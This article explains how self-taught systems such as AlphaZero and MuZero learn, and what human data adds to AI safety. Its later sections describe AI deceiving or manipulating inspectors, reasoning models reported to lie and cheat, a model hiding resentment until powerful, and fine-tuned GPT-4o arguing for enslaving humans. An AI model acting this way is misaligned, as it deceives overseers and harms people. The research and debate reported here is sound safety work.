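# Safety questions raised by AI systems that learn without human examples

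## How AI systems learn without human examples

Most AI systems in wide use learned from human examples, meaning records of what people did, said or wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict human text, a stage called pretraining. A self-taught system gets its abilities mainly from its own experience. It acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Programs for board games reached superhuman strength this way in 2017. Language models now learn partly by the same method after pretraining, and some well-known researchers want to use it to build general AI systems that rely little or not at all on human data.

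Whether an AI system learns from human examples affects safety. Besides teaching skills, the examples tend to make the system act in ways people recognise, so its behaviour is easier to specify, predict and check. How much of this benefit is lost without human examples depends on how the training works.

The general method is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. AlphaZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), illustrates its main parts. The *reward function* is the rule that scores what the system does during training. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and only at the end of the game. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each action in each situation. In chess, AlphaZero's policy covered 4,672 encodable moves, with the probability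 of illegal ones set to zero. The *value function* is the system's learned estimate of the reward still to come, which for AlphaZero meant how well the game was likely to end from a given position. In *self-play*, the system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself. The main alternative to reinforcement learning is *imitation learning*, which trains a system to produce what a person would have produced in the same situation.

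### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero has a single neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The network takes a board position s and returns move probabilities p (the policy) and a single number v (the value). Training starts from random parameters, so the first games are close to random play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Training then proceeds in repeated cycles.

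1. **The network proposes moves.** For the current position it gives p, its first guess at which moves deserve attention, and v, its guess at the outcome.

2. **Tree search improves the proposal.** The program runs 800 simulated lines of play from the position, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation works down a tree of possible moves and favours those that have led to good positions so far, that the network rates as probable, and that earlier simulations have seldom visited. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position and the result updates the averages of every move on the path. After 800 simulations, the share of visits each move received forms a new set of probabilities, π.

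3. **The program plays a move drawn from π**, and does the same for the other side. A little random noise in the search makes sure that unlikely moves get an occasional trial.

4. **The game ends and the rules give the result**, z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.

5. **The network trains on both records.** For each position, training pushes p towards π and v towards z. The updated network then plays the next games.

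The balance in step 2 comes from a formula that AlphaZero took over from its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. At each point the search picks the move a with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the average value found below that move so far, and U is a bonus for exploration:

U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. A move with a high P gets an early bonus that shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the choice eventually depends on the measured values.

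The training loop improves play because search is stronger than the network that guides it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, measured the gap on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, choosing its most probable move, rated 3,055, while the network with search rated 5,185. Training moves some of that extra strength into the network, so the next search uses a stronger network. The network therefore still learns by imitation, but it imitates the program's own search.

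The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. Suppose the network rated a position at v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The term is then 0.64, and training raises v for similar positions.

The second term, a cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It is the sum over all moves of −πₐ log pₐ, where πₐ is the search's probability for move a and pₐ is the network's. In a position with two sensible moves, the search might give 75% of its visits to the first and 25% to the second, while the network had given them probabilities of 40% and 60%. The term would then be about 0.81. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.56, if the network's probabilities equaled the search's.

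The last term, the weight penalty, is a small constant c times the sum of the squared parameters. It discourages extreme parameter values, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the games it trained on. None of the three terms uses human moves or human judgements about good play.

The cycle needs a great deal of experience. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games against itself in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and another 64 training the network. After four hours, it passed Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. The finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, and in shogi it lost eight of 100 to the champion program Elmo. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all settings the same. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats this as AlphaZero's real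 novelty, because earlier programs had been either strong or general, but not both.

### What happened when DeepMind dropped the human games

Early versions of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's ancestor, first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). One network learned by imitation to predict the expert's next move, and was then refined by reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner. This design beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

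AlphaGo Zero skipped the first stage. It was given only the rules of Go, began by playing at random, and trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. DeepMind then tested it against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limits as that match. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, running on a single machine with four of the specialised chips, while its opponent used 48.

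That score is poor evidence about the value of human data, although people often treat it as decisive. The two programs differed in other ways too, including AlphaGo Zero's newer network design. When Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the design changes separately on a fixed set of games, the new type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Either gain alone would be enough to win most games.

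Two further comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the human games. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design only to imitate expert moves from an online Go server. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This shows that self-play can outperform pure imitation, although AlphaGo itself had never relied on imitation alone. The second comparison used AlphaGo Master, which had the newer algorithm and network design but started from human games before improving by self-play. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also kept some hand-built features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the human games were not the only difference between the two programs.

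An AI system can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games, and starting with them gave Master no visible advantage in the end. The paper's explanation is that expert data can limit a system that learns to copy it. The results fit that explanation but don't prove that the human games limited Master.

### How much people still supply

AlphaZero needed no human examples, but its search used the rules of the game to work out which position would follow each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor at DeepMind, MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions. The first turns the observed board or screen into an internal state. The second takes that state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the immediate reward. The third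 predicts a policy and a value from any internal state. Training compares these predictions, five steps ahead, with the search's choices and with what happened in the game, but does not require the internal state to resemble a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 Atari video games and outscored the best earlier method on 42 of them. It learned "without the rules" only in the sense that its search had no access to them. It still played the real game, which returned a new observation and a reward after every move.

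Not all systems that learn without human examples use reinforcement learning. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's 2024 program for olympiad geometry, uses a language model trained to imitate computer-generated theorems and proofs. Language models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero are a mixed case. They improve by reinforcement learning without worked solutions from people, and Absolute Zero also sets its own tasks, but both were first trained on human text.

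| System | Human examples | What people supply as environment | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Expert Go games, then self-play | Rules of Go, hand-built features | Game result |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Rules of Go | Game result |
| AlphaZero | None | Rules of chess, shogi and Go | Game result |
| MuZero | None | A running game; the search gets no rules | Game result or Atari points |
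| AlphaGeometry | None; synthetic problems and proofs | Formal language and rules of deduction | Proof check |
| Language models with self-generated tasks | Large amounts of human text first | Task format and a program that runs or checks answers | Automatic check |
| Ineffable Intelligence's "superlearner" (planned) | Little or none, by stated aim | Not specified in press accounts | Not specified in press accounts |

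In every working system in the table, people still supply the environment, the reward (or another test of success), the architecture and the stopping point. Each of these involves more choice than the phrase "rules only" suggests.

Designers have to define the reward in a way a computer can calculate, even for a game with as clear an outcome as Go. Human scoring in Go relies on the players finishing the borders of their territories, and a beginner program often stops before that. The AlphaGo Zero team therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position, and used ordinary Chinese rules in the test matches. For chess and shogi, the designers also set a maximum game length and declared anything longer a draw.

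The architecture also contained knowledge of the game, since the network's inputs had the grid structure of the board. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that Go is unchanged when the board is turned or flipped. AlphaZero did not, because chess lacks this symmetry, but it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in 60 games out of 100. The researchers decided when to stop training. One AlphaGo Zero run lasted three days and the other 40, and AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps. The network they tested did not change after training.

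Board games suit this method unusually well. A computer can easily run them millions of times, both players see everything, and the winner is clear. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to two-player games of this kind, and the MuZero paper leaves out games with hidden information, such as poker.

### The plan for general systems

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think the method will spread far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience". One of their reasons, quoted by Crouse (2025) in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, is that the knowledge people can extract from human data is approaching a limit in mathematics,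 coding and science. They say experience has no such limit because a system produces more of it by acting, and better systems produce more useful experience. They expect agents to keep learning over months or years and to plan with *world models*, internal simulations that predict the results of an action. MuZero's learned model is a small version of this. Silver and Sutton also propose basing rewards on measurements of the environment.

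The game results support part of this forecast by showing that experience can replace human examples where a computer can run the environment and score the outcome. Silver's ambitions go well beyond such environments. In remarks to WIRED reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, and said that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself. A game of Go ends with a result that both players accept, but someone would have to decide what counts as a good form of government before a system could learn to find one by trial and error.

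According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Silver left DeepMind to pursue the plan at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims for what he calls an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company calls its intended systems superlearners, and Silver's argument for their safety relies partly on simulation. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) describes this in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* as the largest seed round, or first major round of venture funding, in European history. In June, Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* an agreement for the large-scale computing that such training needs.

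Ineffable named six additional cofounders in September 2026, and their backgrounds give some idea of its direction. Four came from DeepMind, and three had worked there with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. His recent research used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Kahn infers that Ineffable will try to automate part of its own research. If so, AI would do some of the work of designing the learning method, which people did themselves for AlphaZero.

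Richard Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in July 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Its algorithms are meant to "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. This differs from both language models and the AlphaZero family. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on positions sampled from its latest 500,000 games. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts of power.

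Sutton and Javed also doubt that simulators can work as well for the real world as they did for Go. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of the venture firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, the fourth human input changes. AlphaZero's designers could finish training, freeze the network and then test it for as long as they liked, but an agent that never stops learning may differ next month from the one that people tested.

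No report yet describes a system built by Ineffable or Oak Lab. Kahn's September 2026 account of Ineffable covers its staff, money and computing power but mentions no technical result. The company confirmed the hires and declined to comment further. The July coverage of Oak Lab is about its aims.

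## What human examples contribute to a system's behaviour

AlphaZero started from random play, so reward and search shaped everything it learned to do. A language model starts its reward training with habits learned from human text. Even before that training, if a user asks how to get out of debt, the model is likely to suggest a budget and very unlikely to suggest burning down the house for the insurance money. The *human prior* is this tendency towards human-like behaviour that a system gets from human examples before reward shapes it. How much it restrains the finished system depends on how strongly reward training keeps the system close to its starting behaviour.

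### The price of unusual behaviour

Reward training starts from a *base policy*, written π₀. For a language model this is the pretrained network or a lightly adjusted version of it. A common training method then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the number β sets its size. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

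KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The divergence is the average, over all actions, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, with each action weighted by its probability under the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same. If the base policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and the new policy takes it half the time, the divergence is about 3.9. If the new policy instead drops an action that the base policy took half the time, and keeps the other actions in their old proportions, the divergence is only 0.7. The penalty therefore discourages strange behaviour more strongly than it discourages the loss of some human behaviour.

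The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) discuss in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and his co-authors read the formula as a belief update in which the base policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the result of combining them. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that also covers whole sequences of actions. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

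Suppose one action earns more reward than the others, which all earn the same. If its base probability is p, it needs a reward advantage of β · ln((1 − p)/p) to become as likely as all the alternatives together. An action with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 needs an advantage of about 9.2β, and one with a base probability of 1 in a billion needs about 20.7β. If the base policy is uniform over 250 actions, any action needs about 5.5β.

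The rarer an action is under the human prior, the larger the reward advantage it needs, but the required advantage grows slowly. A one-in-a-billion action is 100,000 times rarer than a one-in-10,000 action, yet it needs an advantage little more than twice as large. A human prior therefore discourages unhuman behaviour, but a large enough reward can overcome it unless the action's base probability is exactly zero. A uniform policy also resists change, but the penalty is 5.5β for both helping someone and hurting them, so a system that starts there has no built-in preference for the things people normally do.

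Reducing β makes every price fall. The table gives the probability of an action after training if it earns 1 more than each alternative.

| Base probability of the action | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 (uniform policy) | 1.1% | 98.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | under 0.000001% | 0.002% | 33% | 98.6% |

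As β goes to zero, the starting point stops mattering and the policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A language model trained this way would produce the same highest-reward output every time. They cite milder cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

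Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved the same distance. PPO, a standard training algorithm, also limits how far the model can move in each step. A language model can therefore keep much of its human prior without an explicit β if reward training is short. This reasoning is weaker for long training.

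### Move 37

In the second game of its match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played an odd move that became famous as move 37. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using it at 1 in 10,000. According to a remark quoted in an exhibition on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo itself calculated this figure as the likelihood that a player would choose the move. That description fits the network that had learned to predict expert moves, so the figure is probably an estimate AlphaGo learned from human examples.

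Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, although its human-trained network gave the move a low probability. AlphaGo used that network to guide a search that could overrule it, rather than choosing moves by the KL formula. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, an online essay, argues that the move's estimated value must have been very high to make up for its low probability. A system held to human play by the KL formula would also have needed a high value to choose the move. With β at 0.1, and a loss and a win 2 points apart, move 37 would have reached even odds only if it improved the expected result by 0.92 points, which few single moves do.

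In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that Google DeepMind says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Lee played a move with the same odds in the fourth game, and it helped him win his only game of the match. A policy that imitates people in proportion to how often they do things will rarely reproduce their best discoveries, let alone make discoveries that no person has made.

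The formula requires the same advantage for a brilliant action and a harmful one if they are equally rare. At 1 in 10,000, that advantage is 9.2β, so a designer who lowers β to allow more moves like move 37 also lowers the advantage a harmful action needs. The reward therefore has to distinguish between them. In Go this is easy because only the result of the game matters.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models benefit from staying close to their base model, because strong optimisation against a learned measure of good answers tends to produce nonsense that scores well. But an agent that gets its abilities from reward, he says, would not become capable if it were held near its starting point. People who want such an agent to make discoveries therefore have a reason to weaken the restraint.

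### Byrnes's argument for indifference by default

Byrnes works at the Astera Institute and studies how human social instincts might inform AI design. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that without safety techniques that nobody has yet invented, a superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its aims, and would not care whether people lived or died.

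Byrnes argues that an AI that founded and ran innovative companies for years could not do so by acting at random, so something has to explain how it finds the rare actions that work. He thinks only two explanations are plausible in practice. The AI may imitate people, by predicting what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Or it may search for consequences, which means that it has a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. He counts reinforcement learning and planning as forms of search.

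AlphaGo combined imitation of human examples with reinforcement learning, as current language models do, so the proportion of each matters a great deal. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes credits imitation with 99% of what language models can do, and illustrates this with figures he calls "somewhat-made-up". A randomly initialised network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of proving a hard theorem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI judgements to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to 30%.

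In this example, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement when measured in factors of ten, which is somewhat less than Byrnes's 99% but supports his general claim. Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the increase in theorems proved, because it raises the model's success rate from 1% to 30%. Neither measure shows which stage determines the model's character. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb may fail as developers do more reinforcement learning, and says that concern about deception should then rise.

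Pretraining turns observed human behaviour directly into the system's behaviour. When the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. If people in the training text mostly stay kind when circumstances change, the model will tend to do so too. Cohen and Hutter reach a compatible conclusion in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

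Byrnes thinks that people do not turn observation directly into behaviour. To the brain, hearing someone speak is different from moving one's own mouth, and people copy others only when something makes them want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because a friend she admires does it, but avoid it if someone she despises does.

A reinforcement learner can learn what people want without coming to care whether they get it. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queuing gets it for him after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Hunters similarly use their understanding of an animal to kill it.

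Byrnes concludes that a self-taught system treats whatever it learns about people as information for pursuing its goals. It may act kindly when kindness is useful, but this gives little assurance about how it will act when kindness isn't useful. AlphaZero fits this description and is harmless because its actions affect only the game. Byrnes accepts ruthless programs that play chess or design chips. His conclusion becomes alarming for agents that act in the world, where people can help or hinder them.

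The essay argues convincingly that predicting people accurately does not require caring about them, and that nothing in AlphaZero's method would add concern for anyone. Its sharp division between the two sources of competence is less convincing. A commenter on the essay suggests that people also learn from countless small surprises, which seem to involve neither copying nor much pursuit of a goal.

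### Whether long training dilutes the human prior

Byrnes doubts that starting from human text would solve the problem for long, and explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and no new human data, and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry. Byrnes believes that today's language models could not do anything comparable, and that models able to do it would have changed along the way.

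He argues that the models would have to add new ideas to their own parameters and would need some process for choosing which ideas to keep. Errors would pile up unless that process checked whether the ideas worked, but such a check would mean training the models towards a measure of success. Over subjective centuries, more and more of their training would come from that measure, until the original human text had almost no influence.

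The KL formula gives a simple version of the case Byrnes makes in words. Suppose each round of training uses the same reward and takes the previous round's policy as its new base. After one round, the probability of an action is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β). After n rounds, it is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(n · r(a)/β), so the influence of the human prior fades even though each round's policy stays close to the one before. Ten rounds have the same effect as one round with β ten times smaller, so an action that needed an advantage of 9.2β with one round needs only 0.92β with ten.

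One commenter replied that developers could repeat character training throughout, and thought it more than 50% likely that this would be enough to keep such systems nice. The same arithmetic partly supports this reply. If every round also rewards good character with a score c(a), the exponent becomes n · (r(a) + c(a))/β, so the influence of the character score grows as fast as that of the task reward. But good behaviour would then depend on the score instead of the human prior. The system would keep whatever behaviour the score rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, and developers would again have to specify good behaviour as a reward.

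### Evidence from language models trained with more reward

Language models all started from human text, but developers have already increased the share of reinforcement learning in their training. In February 2026, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, described to Byrnes his experience with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Shapira had once expected that even a simple task would push a capable agent towards extreme measures. Instead, Claude Code did hours of skilled work and then stopped to wait for the next instruction. He called this a slight but significant reason for optimism.

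Byrnes replied that the most dangerous future systems would belong to a different paradigm and get their abilities from reward, so a friendly language model is no evidence about them. On this view, almost nothing a language model does could count against his main claim. But he also makes a testable prediction about language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects training on automatically checked tasks to favour success by any means, and so to increase the share of behaviour that is nice only until an opportunity arises. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. These reports, like Liron's experience, are informal evidence. Researchers have also measured safety losses in models that train on their own output.

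*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on whether the effects of early training last. It compares four versions of a model trained first on different discussions of AI. All four then had the same later training, which used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The versions whose early data portrayed AI positively remained better aligned than the baselines.

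The result shows that later training did not erase what the models had learned earlier. But neither later stage used reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that a human prior survives it. In the first stage the models imitated good conversations, and in the second they learned to prefer one given answer to another. They never searched for new ways to earn reward, which is the process Byrnes worries about.

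Bostock (2026) argues in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* that heavy reinforcement learning might wear down a model's character. In his account, a pretrained model can play many characters, and later training selects a helpful one. If a robot run by this character is making coffee and a baby is in the way, the character may never suggest kicking the baby aside, or it may suggest this and then reject it. Large-scale reinforcement learning improves both steps, generating answers and selecting among them, but scores only whether the final answer succeeds. Human text also contains no real superintelligence for the model to imitate, so training would have to extend the character beyond any examples, through a process unlike the way people mature.

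A commenter objected that a model's good behaviour need not break down when it becomes superhuman. The commenter argued that traits developers had strengthened throughout training would mostly persist, and that a model that later turned on people would have had the flaw all along. Bostock and the commenter agree that good behaviour in an ordinary model could hide a problem, but they differ on how often further training would create such a problem. An experiment like the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, with extensive reinforcement learning at the end, would help settle this.

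### Habits without a desire for reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training with reward does not in general produce a system that wants reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot becomes more likely to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. It would not learn to seize the button unless thoughts about the button had previously led to reward. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness, and produced animals that want food and company but have no general desire for fitness.

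If Turner is right, it looks less likely that a system will become ruthless by valuing only reward and taking over its reward channel. A system might learn something like concern for others if that concern was active when it earned reward. But Byrnes's argument does not depend on the system wanting reward. A system that wanted tidy rooms or finished software could still be indifferent to people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepts that a system's goals may differ from its reward function, and expects the difference to usually make matters worse.

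Turner's reply also depends on the starting point. A model pretrained on human text already has human-like computations that reward can strengthen. A network with random parameters has none, so habits of concern would have to appear by chance or because the task favoured them. Turner says he had not analysed pretrained models in reinforcement learning. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. AlphaZero and MuZero plan ahead and compare predicted values, so the essay does not cover them. Byrnes thinks the future systems that worry him will have more in common with MuZero than with language models.

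### Imitating the way people learn

Several commenters disputed the claim that imitation cannot go far beyond human knowledge. They argued that people invent things, so a good enough imitator of people should too. If it also learned human social instincts, it could make discoveries without becoming ruthless.

Byrnes replies that language models imitate what people know better than they imitate how people learn. A model can write like Joe as he is today, or like Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. That does not mean it can reproduce Joe's learning during that month in a way that would work for a subject nobody has yet invented. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he proposes a test in which developers would train a language model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then give the model linear algebra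 textbooks, without changing its parameters, and ask it to extend the subject.

Byrnes predicts that a language model would fail to build up a series of dependent concepts from nothing. Eigenvectors, for example, make sense only to someone who understands matrix multiplication, which in turn depends on earlier ideas. A language model produces each word with a fixed number of processing steps, and he thinks there are too few to work out all of these concepts. Notes would not help, because the model would have to make sense of them from scratch each time. By contrast, a human student's brain changes as she studies, so after ten weeks she can understand a book that baffled her at first.

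One of Byrnes's critics in the discussion agreed that current models would fail but thought later ones might succeed. The critic suggested that a model could write explanations suited to its own way of reading, each preparing it for the next, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. Another commenter pointed to a method from Sakana AI that converts a document directly into changes to a model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as open-ended learning.

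Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it. His prediction is about building a new field, so solving hard problems with existing concepts would not refute it. The critics' best option may also weaken their case, because if reinforcement learning has to teach the model how to learn, the model's discoveries no longer come from imitation alone, which raises the question of dilution again.

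### People as a counterexample

People learn from reward and pursue goals, yet most care about others. Byrnes accepts that this refutes any claim that reward learning must end in callousness. In his view, the brain is a reinforcement learner with an unusual reward function that includes evolved drives to fit in, to be liked and to be kind to friends. Someone with these drives who sees a person looking sad in an ice cream queue learns where to get ice cream and also feels sorry for that person. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guesses that the genome specifies compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. His research tries to work out what those instructions are.

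Byrnes also disagrees with people who expect a superintelligence to care only about outcomes. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, has a preference about how to behave, and may apply all her intelligence to it. Byrnes thinks an AI could combine preferences like this with ambitious goals. He is pessimistic because nobody knows how to write the reward function, and he makes the same complaint about the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose.

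Researchers still dispute how much of human decency comes from innate drives and how much from growing up among people. If much of it comes from upbringing, a self-taught system might learn to care through long contact with humans. Byrnes replies that children absorb their culture because innate drives make them want to. As evidence, he cites attempts to teach psychopaths to care about others, which he says only made them better at faking empathy.

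## Dangers that human data brings and its absence may remove

The psychopaths in Byrnes's example became better at deceiving people by learning more about them. Human text could likewise help an AI system deceive people. It contains lies, threats, prejudice, advice on how to manipulate people and many stories in which machines turn on their makers. A language model learns to predict all of it. A commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* worries about text on rebellious AIs, slave revolts and people who hate dull work. The commenter thinks training might strengthen a character that has such resentments and hides them until the model believes it is powerful enough not to care what people think.

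A self-taught system starts with no human data. AlphaZero cannot flatter or threaten an opponent, because nothing in its training concerned people. If more capable systems could also be kept from learning about people, leaving out human data might make them safer.

### The case for systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give reasons to prefer AI systems that know little about people. They use "human model" to mean a system's learned account of what people prefer, approve of or do, including any imitation of human thought. A system trained on approval ratings therefore has a human model even if it has never read human text.

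Their main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose developers ask a powerful AI to design a city's transit network. They test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive evidence. If the system has learned a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people find convincing, the design may be better at persuading inspectors than at serving passengers.

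Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and inspectors approve every good design and one in ten bad ones. Then 91% of approved designs are good. If the system has learned what inspectors overlook, and eight in ten of its bad designs get through, that figure falls to 56%, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

A system that has no model of people can still produce designs that fool its developers. When developers reject designs that look bad and adjust the system until its designs look right, they also select for designs that look right but aren't. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when developers audit and change the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval all the time.

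Programming mistakes may do less harm in a system that has learned little about people. If a programmer reverses a plus or minus sign in a system meant to satisfy human preferences, the system might pursue whatever people want least. The same mistake in a puzzle solver would make it bad at solving puzzles. A system that predicts people accurately would also need only a small change to manipulate them, since it could use the same knowledge to predict what they will fail to notice. And if a system acts on human values, an outsider could try to control it by threatening what people value.

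Two of their concerns are more speculative. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people might develop parts with goals of their own. They think human modelling adds only a little to the second risk.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider these arguments decisive, and they give reasons why avoiding human models is hard. Human preferences are a rich source of information about what would be useful, and a system without it needs another way to learn what people want. Even if a system could prove any theorem, people would still have to work out how theorems make the future better. Tasks also contain information about people, since a transit network has to suit human passengers and even an abstract puzzle reflects its designer. Modelling people may also be the best way to do some jobs, so developers who avoid it could fall behind.

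They conclude that developers should decide early on whether to model people very well or not at all. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, so the second option suits self-taught systems well.

### Narrow training that produced broad hostility

Experiments on language models first trained on human text give some evidence that the text taught them harmful behaviour that later training can bring out. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow task, using 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

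OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

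A later study by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, shows the size of the effect more clearly. They trained four openly available models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained matching controls on good advice. Each model answered eight open-ended questions about 30 times each, and another language model graded the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers from the models trained on harmful advice were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% from the controls.

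The leading explanation is that the models had learned to represent many kinds of character from their original training text. A malicious or reckless character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes that whole character more active. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

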